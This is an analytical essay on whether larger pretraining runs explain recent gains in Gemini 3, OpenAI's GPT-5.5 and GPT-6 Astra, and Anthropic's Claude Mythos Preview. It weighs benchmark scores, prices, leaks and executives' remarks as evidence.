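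Borgeaud thought scale still mattered, alongside better architecture and data, and did not think the scaling laws had failed. The laws are also useful for finding small improvements. A lab can train a series of small models with and without a new idea, fit a curve to each series and predict whether the gap will last at full size. Ideas that help small models often help less as models grow, and this method lets a lab find that out with fairly little compute.

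He also described a move from effectively unlimited data to limited data. With unlimited text, the obvious way to use extra compute is to train a bigger model on more of it. Once text is limited, researchers focus on choosing it better, learning more from each token and generating synthetic data, which he thought labs had to use with care.

This sounds close to Sutskever's fossil-fuel argument, but when the audience at NeurIPS asked Dean whether Google was running out of pretraining data, he said, "I don't quite buy it." He pointed out that Gemini had trained on only part of the available video. He also said that weaker models fill the web with text that can make a new model worse, and that his colleagues spend a lot of time filtering it out. Dean and Borgeaud can both be right, because good text can be scarce while video is plentiful. But Sutskever was worried about text, and Dean's answer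 doesn't settle how much video helps a model with text.

Dean also called pretraining a zero-sum game, since adding one kind of data to the mix displaces another. Logan Kilpatrick, who works with developers at Google DeepMind, made a related point in a May 2026 discussion with Dean, Vinyals and two other Gemini leaders (The Transcript Desk, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*). He was surprised by how much effort it takes to merge a new capability into a single model, because the team often has to make up for losses elsewhere. Google's researchers were describing careful work on the training recipe, but if the training budget is the constraint, a larger run would ease some of the difficulties they mentioned.

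### What the benchmarks and the model card add

The gains over Gemini 2.5 Pro were large, and 2.5 Pro was not a weak model to start from. Pichai, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, noted that it had topped LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, for over six months. Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, transcribed Google's comparison:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
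|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 21.6% | 37.5% | 26.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 4.9% | 31.1% | 17.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 86.4% | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics, no tools) | 88.0% | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| MathArena Apex (hard contest mathematics) | 0.5% | 23.4% | 1.0% |

The smaller gains are on benchmarks where scores were already near the maximum. On one of these, GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3 Pro made about 40 percent fewer errors than its predecessor.

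Dean's remarks at NeurIPS are a reason for caution about some of the other gains. He said that when Gemini scores between 5 and 30 percent on a test, the team is in its "comfort zone" and can give that ability more attention. Two of the biggest jumps came on tests where Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in or just below that range: Humanity's Last Exam (21.6 percent) and ARC-AGI-2 (4.9 percent). The MathArena Apex result is more surprising, because Dean thought a score near zero was usually hard to raise.

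Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Gemini 3 therefore had its own pretraining run, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation for its improvement, that Google just gave the Gemini 2.5 base model better post-training.

Google DeepMind also describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts model and credits "developments to the model architecture" for part of the improvement. It trained the model on Google's TPU chips, using text, code, images, audio and video. The data included licensed material, data from users of Google's products and synthetic data. Post-training included reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. The model card therefore confirms a new architecture and a new training run, but it gives no parameter count, token count or training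 compute figure, so it doesn't show whether Google scaled up pretraining.

### Why finished scores can't separate the stages

Google changed at least the base model and the post-training between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and tested these changes together. To measure the effect of each, it would also need to test the new base model with the old post-training and the old base model with the new post-training.

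A hypothetical example shows what we could learn from those models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the actual scores were 21.6 percent for the old base with the old post-training and 37.5 percent for the new base with the new post-training, a gain of 15.9 points. Suppose the new base with the old post-training scored 30 percent, and the old base with the new post-training scored 25. The better base alone would then add 8.4 points and the better post-training alone 3.4, leaving 4.1 points that appear only when the two are combined. Whether to credit those 4.1 points to pretraining is partly a judgment call. With different invented scores, post-training would account for more of the gain than pretraining, and the published scores would be the same.

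Scores also depend on how long a model thinks, which further complicates the comparison. Google announced Gemini 3 with an optional mode, Deep Think, in which the same model thinks longer before answering. According to Pichai's announcement, Deep Think raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31.1 to 45.1 percent, with the help of code execution. That 14-point gain involved no new pretraining, yet it equals more than half the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the mode added only 3.5 points, less than a quarter of the gap between the generations.

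Some benchmarks in the table are better evidence of a pretraining gain than others. The AIME result is nearly useless, since reasoning reinforcement learning had already taken o3-mini, a small model, far past GPT-4.5 on an earlier year's AIME. ARC-AGI-2 is also weak evidence, because extra thinking raises its scores a lot. Humanity's Last Exam is a little better, because many of its questions require obscure knowledge and extra thinking helped less. The best evidence would be the loss of both base models on the same held-out text, or their scores before any post-training, but Google published neither.

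A test of factual recall comes closest to filling the gap, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining and usually can't work out a fact it doesn't know by reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1 percent on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test on which GPT-4.5 had done well. Results on a harder recall test then became the main evidence in an argument about the model's size.

### How large is Gemini 3?

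*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (the answer is 24.8). The models have no search engine or other tools and are told to answer only if confident. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so declining to answer counts the same as a wrong answer. The highest accuracy in the paper, which predates Gemini 3's result, was 39 percent, achieved by both GPT-5 and Grok 4.

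Artificial Analysis inferred from Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy that it "is a very large model". In a passage that Kellogg quotes, the company reported a high correlation between accuracy and size among open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public. It found no such correlation for the hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

The reasoning is sensible, since a model with more parameters can store more facts. The test also seems to measure stored knowledge more than reasoning skill. GPT-5 still ranked in the top ten of 36 models for accuracy with only minimal reasoning, and Jackson and colleagues found that a model's general intelligence score poorly predicted how much it knew.

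But accuracy also depends on other things, such as how often a model guesses, which post-training can change. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36 percent and, by the figures in the paper, got about 31 percent of the questions wrong. It left most of the remaining third unanswered. If it had guessed on those and got one in ten right, it would have matched GPT-5 and Grok 4. Guessing can explain a gap of three points, though probably not a very large one.

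Data is the bigger problem for the inference, because the correlation comes from models that other companies trained on their own data. Google has spent decades crawling the web, and it may have better collections of facts or better ways of teaching them to a model. In that case a Google model would answer more of the questions correctly than an open model of the same size, and the correlation would overestimate its size. The age of the data is probably not a factor, since Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff is January 2025 and fewer than 2 percent of the questions depend on anything published after 2024.

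Kellogg offers two more arguments that the model is very large. He paraphrases a remark by Demis Hassabis that a new major version number at Google means an order of magnitude more scale, while a minor one means more reinforcement learning. He also cites an outside estimate of 7.5 trillion parameters, which is weak evidence because it depends heavily on one hardware assumption. Its author had assumed that Google's newest chips store each parameter in four bits, and cut the estimate to about 5 trillion when there turned out to be no evidence for this.

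The investor Tomasz Tunguz claimed instead that Gemini 3 has one trillion parameters, the same as Gemini 2.5. He gave no source, and Google has confirmed neither claim. The knowledge test gives some reason to think that Gemini 3 is large, and I put more weight on it than on an unsourced number. But it can't show whether Gemini 3 is larger than Gemini 2.5, or by how much.

Even a confirmed parameter count would not be enough to work out how much compute Google used. If Google added experts and kept the active parameters the same, Gemini 3 could have far more parameters than Gemini 2.5 without needing more compute to train. If Tunguz is right that the size didn't change, Google could still have trained on several times more data, which would have taken several times more compute.

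In the May 2026 discussion, Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of the Gemini leaders, said that current models "aren't actually that much bigger" than those of three or four years earlier and that they still had an "insane amount of capacity" to fill, according to The Transcript Desk. It isn't clear whether he meant total or active parameters. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and used all of them for every token, so a sparse model with several trillion parameters could do less arithmetic per token than PaLM. Still, his remark fits better with an improved recipe than with a huge increase in size.

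### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google kept building on Gemini 3 Pro for months. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (July 2026), which European Union law requires, lists Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models "based on Gemini 3 Pro". This fits the remark about version numbers that Kellogg attributes to Hassabis, at least for minor versions. Google also says in the summary that it used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data. The form shows little about scale because its top band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which would include both Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens and ten times that amount.

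"Based on" need not mean that the models share the same weights. The Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper line, and Vinyals said in the May discussion that the company makes them so capable through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a large "teacher". He had not expected this to keep working generation after generation, but each new Flash model was matching or beating the previous Pro. Distillation helps justify the cost of a large base model even if few customers want to use it, because Google can recover some of the money through small models that are cheap to serve.

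In September 2026 Kavukcuoglu, by then the head of Google DeepMind, said that the next model, Gemini 4, was near release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. *Gemini 4 Pro全新曝光，实测碾压Opus 5.5* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Xin Zhiyuan (新智元), reported that Kavukcuoglu had confirmed the model was in early post-training. It also reported that pretraining had been largely complete after only two months, well ahead of schedule.

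The length of a training run is a poor guide to its size. A cluster ten times as fast as the one behind GPT-4 would do more than six times as much computation in two months as GPT-4's run did in its reported 90 to 100 days. The two-month schedule could therefore reflect a bigger cluster, a more efficient recipe or a modest run. Google's remarks about it don't establish that Gemini 4 was a much larger run than Gemini 3, though it would have been if major version numbers mean an order of magnitude more scale.

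The Information called the release long-awaited, after Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had led with a new base model in November 2025, then spent much of the following year improving and distilling it while its rivals moved ahead. We would expect roughly this pattern if post-training brings smaller returns on an ageing base, but also if Google were worse at post-training than its rivals, as Lambert's gossip implied.

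## OpenAI's new base models from GPT-4o to GPT-6

In the reverse order from Google, OpenAI competed through 2025 with better post-training on what seemed to be an old base model, then released a new base model in 2026. On 28 November 2025, ten days after the release of Gemini 3, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7*, published by SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI's leading researchers had not finished a "successful full-scale pre-training run" that the company then "broadly deployed" as a new frontier model since GPT-4o, from May 2024. Other outlets soon repeated the claim.

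### The wording of the SemiAnalysis claim

The sentence's qualifiers matter. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Runs Back to Scaling Laws* left out "successful" and "broadly deployed" and reported that OpenAI had completed no full-scale pretraining run for any next-generation model since GPT-4o, which is false because GPT-4.5 was such a run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably meant it to become GPT-5. Bell agrees in *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, a podcast for programmers, saying that OpenAI started the run in mid-2023 under the codename Orion, released the result under a smaller number, and later withdrew it. Bell's figure of $500 million for the cost is second-hand, but Epoch AI's own guess is only slightly lower.

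Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as success. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on science, mathematics, coding and factual recall, and tmychow estimates that it did about as well as expected for its compute. It failed as a product because it cost too much to run for what it added. Whether it was "broadly deployed" is also a matter of judgement, since OpenAI did sell it for a while. The narrower claim that no newly pretrained large model became OpenAI's main product for eighteen months still holds.

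Analytics India Magazine also attributes to SemiAnalysis the view that GPT-5 is a heavily fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis's original sentence comes close to implying this, since OpenAI deployed GPT-5 broadly, but it is also consistent with GPT-5 having a new base model that was less than "full-scale".

Patel and colleagues made the claim about OpenAI while arguing that Google's TPU chips had become a serious rival to Nvidia's. They presented OpenAI's gap as a sign of the "significant technical hurdle" that Google's chips had cleared. They gave no source for the claim, and the inference about chips is weak because OpenAI trained its earlier models, and later GPT-5.5, on Nvidia's chips.

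### Shallotpeat and Garlic

In November 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had warned researchers to expect "rough vibes" as Google advanced. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges*, OpenAI was working on a model codenamed Shallotpeat that was meant to fix problems in its pretraining process. Sun (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google* that Altman had told staff about the model in October.

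In early December, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told some colleagues about another model, codenamed Garlic. He reportedly said it was doing well against Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in the company's own tests of coding and reasoning. The report relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of the remarks. Sun adds that Garlic used bug fixes OpenAI had worked out while pretraining Shallotpeat.

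Bugs of this kind can be hard to detect because they don't necessarily crash the pretraining run. The model may just learn a little less from each token than it should, and the team finds out only when the loss at large scale is higher than predicted from the small runs. If this happened at OpenAI, it would look to outsiders very much like a scaling law breaking down, but the solution would be to fix the bug.

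The Indian Panorama's *OpenAI working on a secret Garlic AI model to challenge Google Gemini* reports Chen as saying that the team could now "infuse a smaller model with the same amount of knowledge" that had previously needed a much larger one, and that Garlic had beaten OpenAI's "previous best" in pretraining. If accurate, this is good evidence that pretraining had improved, but it gives no evidence that larger runs were the reason. Chen's claim is that OpenAI had become more compute-efficient and could get from a smaller model what it had gotten from GPT-4.5.

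The accounts from eWeek, Sun and The Indian Panorama all describe reported internal messages and conversations, and much of their material comes from The Information, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But the reports are specific, and Chen soon said something similar in public.

### What Chen said on record

In the Core Memory podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, on 1 December 2025, Chen said that he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been "supercharging our pre-training efforts for the last half year", building up a "muscle" and a star team around it. He thought that, as a result, OpenAI could "go head-to-head with Gemini 3 easily on pre-training", and said it already had internal models that performed at Gemini 3's level.

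Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that OpenAI "lost a little bit of muscle" in pretraining and post-training by putting two years into reasoning. He rejected the idea that scaling was dead, saw "a lot of room" in pretraining, and said the company had begun to train much stronger models.

These remarks are fairly consistent with the anonymous reports, since a team that stops practising something difficult will make more mistakes when it returns to it. But Chen didn't say that a large run had failed, and an executive might use "lost a little bit of muscle" to describe either a year of benign neglect or an expensive failure. His comparison with Gemini 3 is also hard to use as evidence, because neither company had published a loss figure for the models being compared.

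Chen said that when OpenAI bet on reasoning more than two years earlier, pretraining and post-training were both "working great", and investing in something else was unpopular. He and Pachocki rank about 300 research projects every month or two, and he said that more of the company's compute goes to exploratory work than to training the models it releases. When a lab with a fixed stock of chips puts so much compute into other research, its base models can become outdated even if nobody has decided that pretraining has stopped improving models.

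### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI, working from outside OpenAI, had reached a similar explanation in September 2025. It estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Counting experiments as well, it thinks GPT-5 probably used more, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This would mean OpenAI shifted compute from the final run to experiments and other supporting work without reducing the total.

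Reasoning methods had made spending on post-training much more effective than spending on pretraining, but that alone doesn't explain why OpenAI used a smaller model. It could have applied the new training to GPT-4.5, which it already had. Epoch AI argues that this would have been slow. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many long attempts at each task, and every token takes more compute on a larger model, so each experiment takes longer and uses more chips. The training also needs a large supply of good tasks, which people have to design and collect. OpenAI had little time for either, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. It was quicker to push the new methods as far as they would go on a smaller model.

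Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from its old level of 1% of the pretraining budget to 100% in eight months. A lab could therefore get about a year of rapid gains from an existing base before further gains became expensive.

OpenAI was typical in this. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, but some of those runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not produce clearly better models. Anthropic was not known for trouble with pretraining, so a small base model in 2025 does not by itself indicate failure.

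Epoch AI's account explains why OpenAI didn't build its new flagship on a bigger base model, but not why it would have kept using a base from early 2024, if GPT-5 did use one. Training a new base of the same size, with better methods and newer data, would have cost a small fraction of a $9 billion research budget and would not have slowed down reinforcement learning. If OpenAI went fifteen months without replacing the base, neglect or technical trouble seems a better explanation than economics.

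Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the old trend, probably using much more training compute than GPT-5 and more than GPT-4.5. It cautioned that good pretraining data or good reinforcement learning tasks might run short, and that training compute is hard to define. For example, if a lab uses a huge model to write training data for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the huge model's compute should count toward the smaller one's total.

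### GPT-5.5, a new base after two years

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, may already have had a different base model. Its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, was 11 months later than GPT-5.1's, and its price was 40 percent higher. Neither fact is decisive, because mid-training on recent text can make the cutoff later without a new base, and companies change prices for many reasons. The Information had guessed that Garlic would be released as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, and OpenAI may have used some of the work on Garlic in models with other names.

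GPT-5.5 is a clearer case. In March 2026, Altman told employees that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" within weeks, according to a report by The Information relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI would also shut down its video app, Sora, to free computing capacity for Spud and other priorities.

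Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then confirmed on record that he thinks of Spud "as a new base, as a new pretrain". In the interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he also described it as "maybe two years worth of research" coming to fruition. He had spent most of the previous 18 months working on the company's GPU infrastructure and helping the teams that write its training software to "scale up with these big runs".

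Two years before that interview was roughly the time of GPT-4o. Brockman's dates suggest that OpenAI never stopped doing pretraining research, and that his own work on large-scale infrastructure was under way well before Chen's half year of "supercharging". But OpenAI had no finished model to show for this work.

GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* identified it as Spud. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* called it the first base model that OpenAI had retrained in full since GPT-4.5, and most people have adopted that reading since. The results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) look like this, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison:

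| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 75.1% | 82.7% | 69.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (hardest mathematics) | 27.1% | 35.4% | 22.9% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 47.6% | 51.7% | 43.8% |
| Expert-SWE (coding tasks of about 20 hours) | 68.5% | 73.1% | – |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 75.0% | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| GDPval (professional work) | 83.0% | 84.9% | 80.3% |
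| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software) | 57.7% | 58.6% | 64.3% |

The gains in this table are modest, and none is close to the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.5 failed about 30 percent fewer Terminal-Bench tasks than GPT-5.4, but only 2 percent fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and it also trailed Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro.

The comparison may be harder on GPT-5.5 than it looks, however. GPT-5.4 came near the end of a long series of releases that OpenAI had improved mainly through post-training, whereas GPT-5.5 was the first release on its base. If pretraining ended only shortly before Altman's memo, OpenAI had less than two months to post-train it. Brockman had told Kantrowitz that the first release would be "an early version of what we have coming". Since GPT-5.5 overtook a heavily post-trained model so quickly, its new base probably contributed to the improvement. But a lab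 can speed up post-training by teaching a new model to imitate its predecessor. If OpenAI did this, some of GPT-5.5's abilities at release came indirectly from GPT-5.4's reinforcement learning.

OpenAI emphasized GPT-5.5's efficiency as much as its scores. The model used significantly fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on the same coding tasks and generated each token just as fast. It cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice GPT-5.4's price, so customers saved money only on tasks where it used less than half as many tokens. tmychow had predicted this trade-off, in which a more capable model offsets its higher price by using fewer tokens to reason. Training can also teach a model to be brief without changing its base, so the saving in tokens only suggests that the base model improved.

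### How large is GPT-5.5?

OpenAI announced no parameter count, and people disagree about what the available evidence suggests about GPT-5.5's size. Those who think it is much bigger than GPT-5.4 can point to its price, which is double that of GPT-5.4. The new price is close to that of Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic's large-model line that cost $5 and $25. Before commenting on speed in its announcement, OpenAI also wrote that "larger, more capable models are often slower to serve", which would be odd to mention if the model hadn't grown. When Kantrowitz asked what Spud would be able to do, Brockman talked about "big model smell", the sense users get that a model understands them without much explanation.

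Prices are a poor ruler, though, as OpenAI's own list shows:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | $75 | $150 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (price in September 2026) | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | $10 | $50 |

If price were proportional to size, GPT-5.5 would be between a fifth and a fifteenth as large as GPT-4.5. Some outside observers think the two are about the same size and that newer chips explain the price difference. A few have wondered whether GPT-5.5 is GPT-4.5's base with reasoning training added, partly because Brockman's "I think of Spud as" sounded like a hedge. That reading doesn't fit well with the rest of his answer, in which he explained that pretraining produces a new base model and that OpenAI then builds further improvements on it.

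GPT-5.5 is probably larger than GPT-5.4, but we don't know by how much, or whether it is larger than GPT-4.5. It is therefore good evidence that OpenAI considered a new base model worth training, but much weaker evidence that the improvement came from the extra size.

Chen's account leaves both possibilities open. In June 2026 he told the podcast Latent Space that pretraining was not dead because OpenAI had always found "better engineering or some new research insight" to get past each apparent limit, an explanation that does not mention more chips.

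### GPT-6 Astra and its uneven scores

SemiAnalysis told clients in a note of 9 July that OpenAI "has overcome their pre-training issues" and was working on a much larger model codenamed Doug. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) reprints the note. SemiAnalysis gave no source, as with its claim the previous November, but the note is still some evidence because the firm had earlier publicised the problem it now considered solved.

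Doug may or may not be the model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman called Astra a "generational leap" and suggested that people might eventually see it as the arrival of AGI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI did not say how much each contributed.

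Astra scored 98 percent on a revised version of FrontierMath Tier 4. Less than five months before, GPT-5.5 had scored 35.4 percent on the earlier version. Astra also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes.

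On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported much less favorable results. Astra scored 61 on its Intelligence Index, which averages a range of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 61, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Astra used about 10 percent fewer output tokens than Sol but cost 2.5 times as much per token, so each task cost 75 percent more.

The index hides some large gains and losses on individual tests. Astra gained 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam and about 80 rating points on a test of long office projects. It lost about 80 on another test of professional work, and two or three points in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. On a separate index for coding agents, Astra scored 67, two points above Sol, with about a third of the tokens. At 2.5 times the price, Astra breaks even when it uses 40 percent as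 many tokens, so it cost less than Sol on the coding index but more on the general index.

This pattern makes it harder to credit pretraining with Astra's best results. Sutskever argued that pretraining makes a model better at everything more or less uniformly, but Astra improved much more on some tasks than on others. Its mathematics result in particular is what one would expect from heavy reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, as o3-mini had already shown on a smaller scale. A better base model may have made that training more effective, but we can't tell from the score.

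Factual recall is better evidence about the base model, because post-training adds few new facts. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of obscure knowledge, Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's. Its hallucination rate was 51 percent, compared with Sol's 92 percent, almost certainly because OpenAI had trained it to decline to answer when unsure. The 4 points therefore understate the difference in recall, since Sol guessed at nearly everything and probably got a few answers right by luck. For example, if Astra declined a further fifth of all the questions and would have guessed a tenth of those correctly, guessing as often as Sol would have raised its lead to 6 points. Astra could probably recall more facts than Sol, which suggests a better or bigger base model, though the difference is moderate.

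Scores and prices don't show how much compute a training run used, so they can't confirm or refute Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Failed runs, a choice or too little hardware

Failed training runs may explain why OpenAI took so long, but the evidence for them comes mostly from anonymous sources. It consists of The Information's report that OpenAI had struggled, the bug fixes for Shallotpeat, and the "issues" that SemiAnalysis later said were over. Chen's comment about lost muscle supports a milder version of this explanation. It seems likely that at least one pretraining effort in 2025 went worse than planned. Nobody has shown publicly that a very large run collapsed, and a company could have all these problems with models of ordinary size.

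The decision to spend on reasoning is much better documented. Chen described it openly, Epoch AI explained why it was sensible, and other labs held back from very large base models over the same period. It explains the period up to GPT-5's release well, but is less convincing for the months afterwards, when OpenAI admitted that Google had caught up, partly because of better pretraining.

To serve a model quickly, a company needs to fit all its parameters into the memory of chips that can exchange data at very high speed. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so the company has to split the model across several servers, and the slower links between them reduce its speed. Nvidia's newer NVL72 systems join 72 chips into one fast unit. The GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory,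 according to Patel and colleagues, so a unit of 72 holds about 20 terabytes. OpenAI says that it designed GPT-5.5 together with these systems, trained it with them and serves it on them. It also used its coding agent to rewrite how it divides work among the chips, which raised token generation speed by more than 20 percent.

The same limit would have affected training. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, so a model that is slow and expensive to serve, as GPT-4.5 was, is also slow and expensive to teach to reason. This makes OpenAI's preference for reasoning hard to separate from its shortage of suitable hardware. It chose to improve a small model partly because its chips in 2024 and early 2025 made a large one so slow and expensive to run. Epoch AI mentioned serving costs only in a footnote, reasoning that OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.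 Distillation would have reduced the cost of serving customers, but OpenAI would still have had to post-train the large model first.

Hardware can't be the whole explanation either. Google released Gemini 3 on its own chips five months before GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's existing servers could have run a new base model of GPT-4o's size. The most likely explanation is a mix of causes that changed over time. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 before it had the machines to serve such a large model cheaply or teach it to reason. It then turned to a method that improved small models faster, and neglected pretraining while that method kept working. When it returned to pretraining in the middle of 2025, it had to fix bugs and wait for new systems, including those at its site in Abilene, Texas. Of these causes, only the bugs would count as a failure of pretraining, and they aren't evidence that the scaling law has stopped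 holding.

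## Claude Mythos and the return to larger models at Anthropic

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, sixteen days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, who could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Many observers took it as the clearest evidence so far that a bigger base model performs better. Anthropic did not disclose the model's parameter count or training compute, so the observers' view is based on a leak, a high price and a jump in scores.

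### A tier above Opus

Until then, Anthropic had sold models in three sizes, with Haiku the smallest, Sonnet in the middle and Opus the largest. Leaked material described a new tier called Capybara, larger and smarter than Opus. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Mythos Preview's jump in capability, places the model in that tier.

Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times the price of Opus 4.6 ($5 and $25). This ratio is at best a hint about the models' relative numbers of active parameters, since the price also includes whatever margin Anthropic could charge while chips were scarce. Opus prices had also dropped by two-thirds in three months, from $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5, perhaps because Anthropic had better hardware for serving large models. Mythos Preview cost only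 1.7 times as much as Opus 4.1.

If Mythos did have five times the active parameters of Opus 4.6, the 6ND rule implies that training it on the same number of tokens would take five times the compute. If Anthropic had also increased the tokens in proportion, it would take 25 times the compute. The price alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

### What the larger model gained

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds internal benchmarks to public ones. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161.

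GPT-4.5 had made a jump of about the same size. It scored 137.2 on Epoch AI's original index, 7.4 points above the 129.8 of the latest version of GPT-4o. The two indexes are not strictly comparable, and the margin of error on GPT-4.5's score is wide. Still, GPT-4.5 disappointed people while Mythos Preview alarmed them, likely because OpenAI was already selling a model that scored higher than GPT-4.5. That model, o1, scored 142.3 and had reasoning training, while GPT-4.5 came without reasoning reinforcement learning. Mythos Preview had both the new base and the reasoning training, so its eight-point gain was over Anthropic's best previous model.

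Mythos Preview also outperformed Opus 4.6 on long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what its tests could measure. In Anthropic's own tests, the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. These results are poor evidence about pretraining, because reinforcement learning on long tasks is the obvious way to improve at them.

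Factual recall is again better evidence about the base model. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 on recall tests such as SimpleQA. Post-training could explain why it also hallucinated much less, but the recall scores are hard to explain without a better base model. They are the best public sign that Anthropic's pretraining had improved. As with Gemini 3, they can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of data.

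### The bend in Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic's models had climbed its index in nearly a straight line for two years, and Mythos Preview landed well above that line. In the system card, the long technical document it publishes with a model, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores and tried two places for the bend:

| Bend placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
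|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio more than doubles when the bend moves by one model, so it depends heavily on a few data points. "Over eight months of progress in two" comes from the larger ratio, since 4.28 times two months is 8.6 months. Six or seven months is probably closer, which is still a remarkable result for two months. At 67.4 points a year, Anthropic's score would have risen by 11 points between the two announcements, but it rose by about eight. At the old pace of 15.7 points a year, an eight-point gain takes about six months. Anthropic later refitted the old trend at 13.6 points a year and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, which makes the whole gain worth about seven months.

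According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's cautions about the index include that too few benchmarks are hard enough for the new model, that the score shifts with the choice of tests, and that the internal and public data overlap little. Anthropic may also have optimised more for its internal benchmarks than for others. The technology writer Ramez Naam rescaled the scores to match Epoch AI's and got a less impressive jump, but he used a Claude model for the calculation, and at least one of its figures was wrong.

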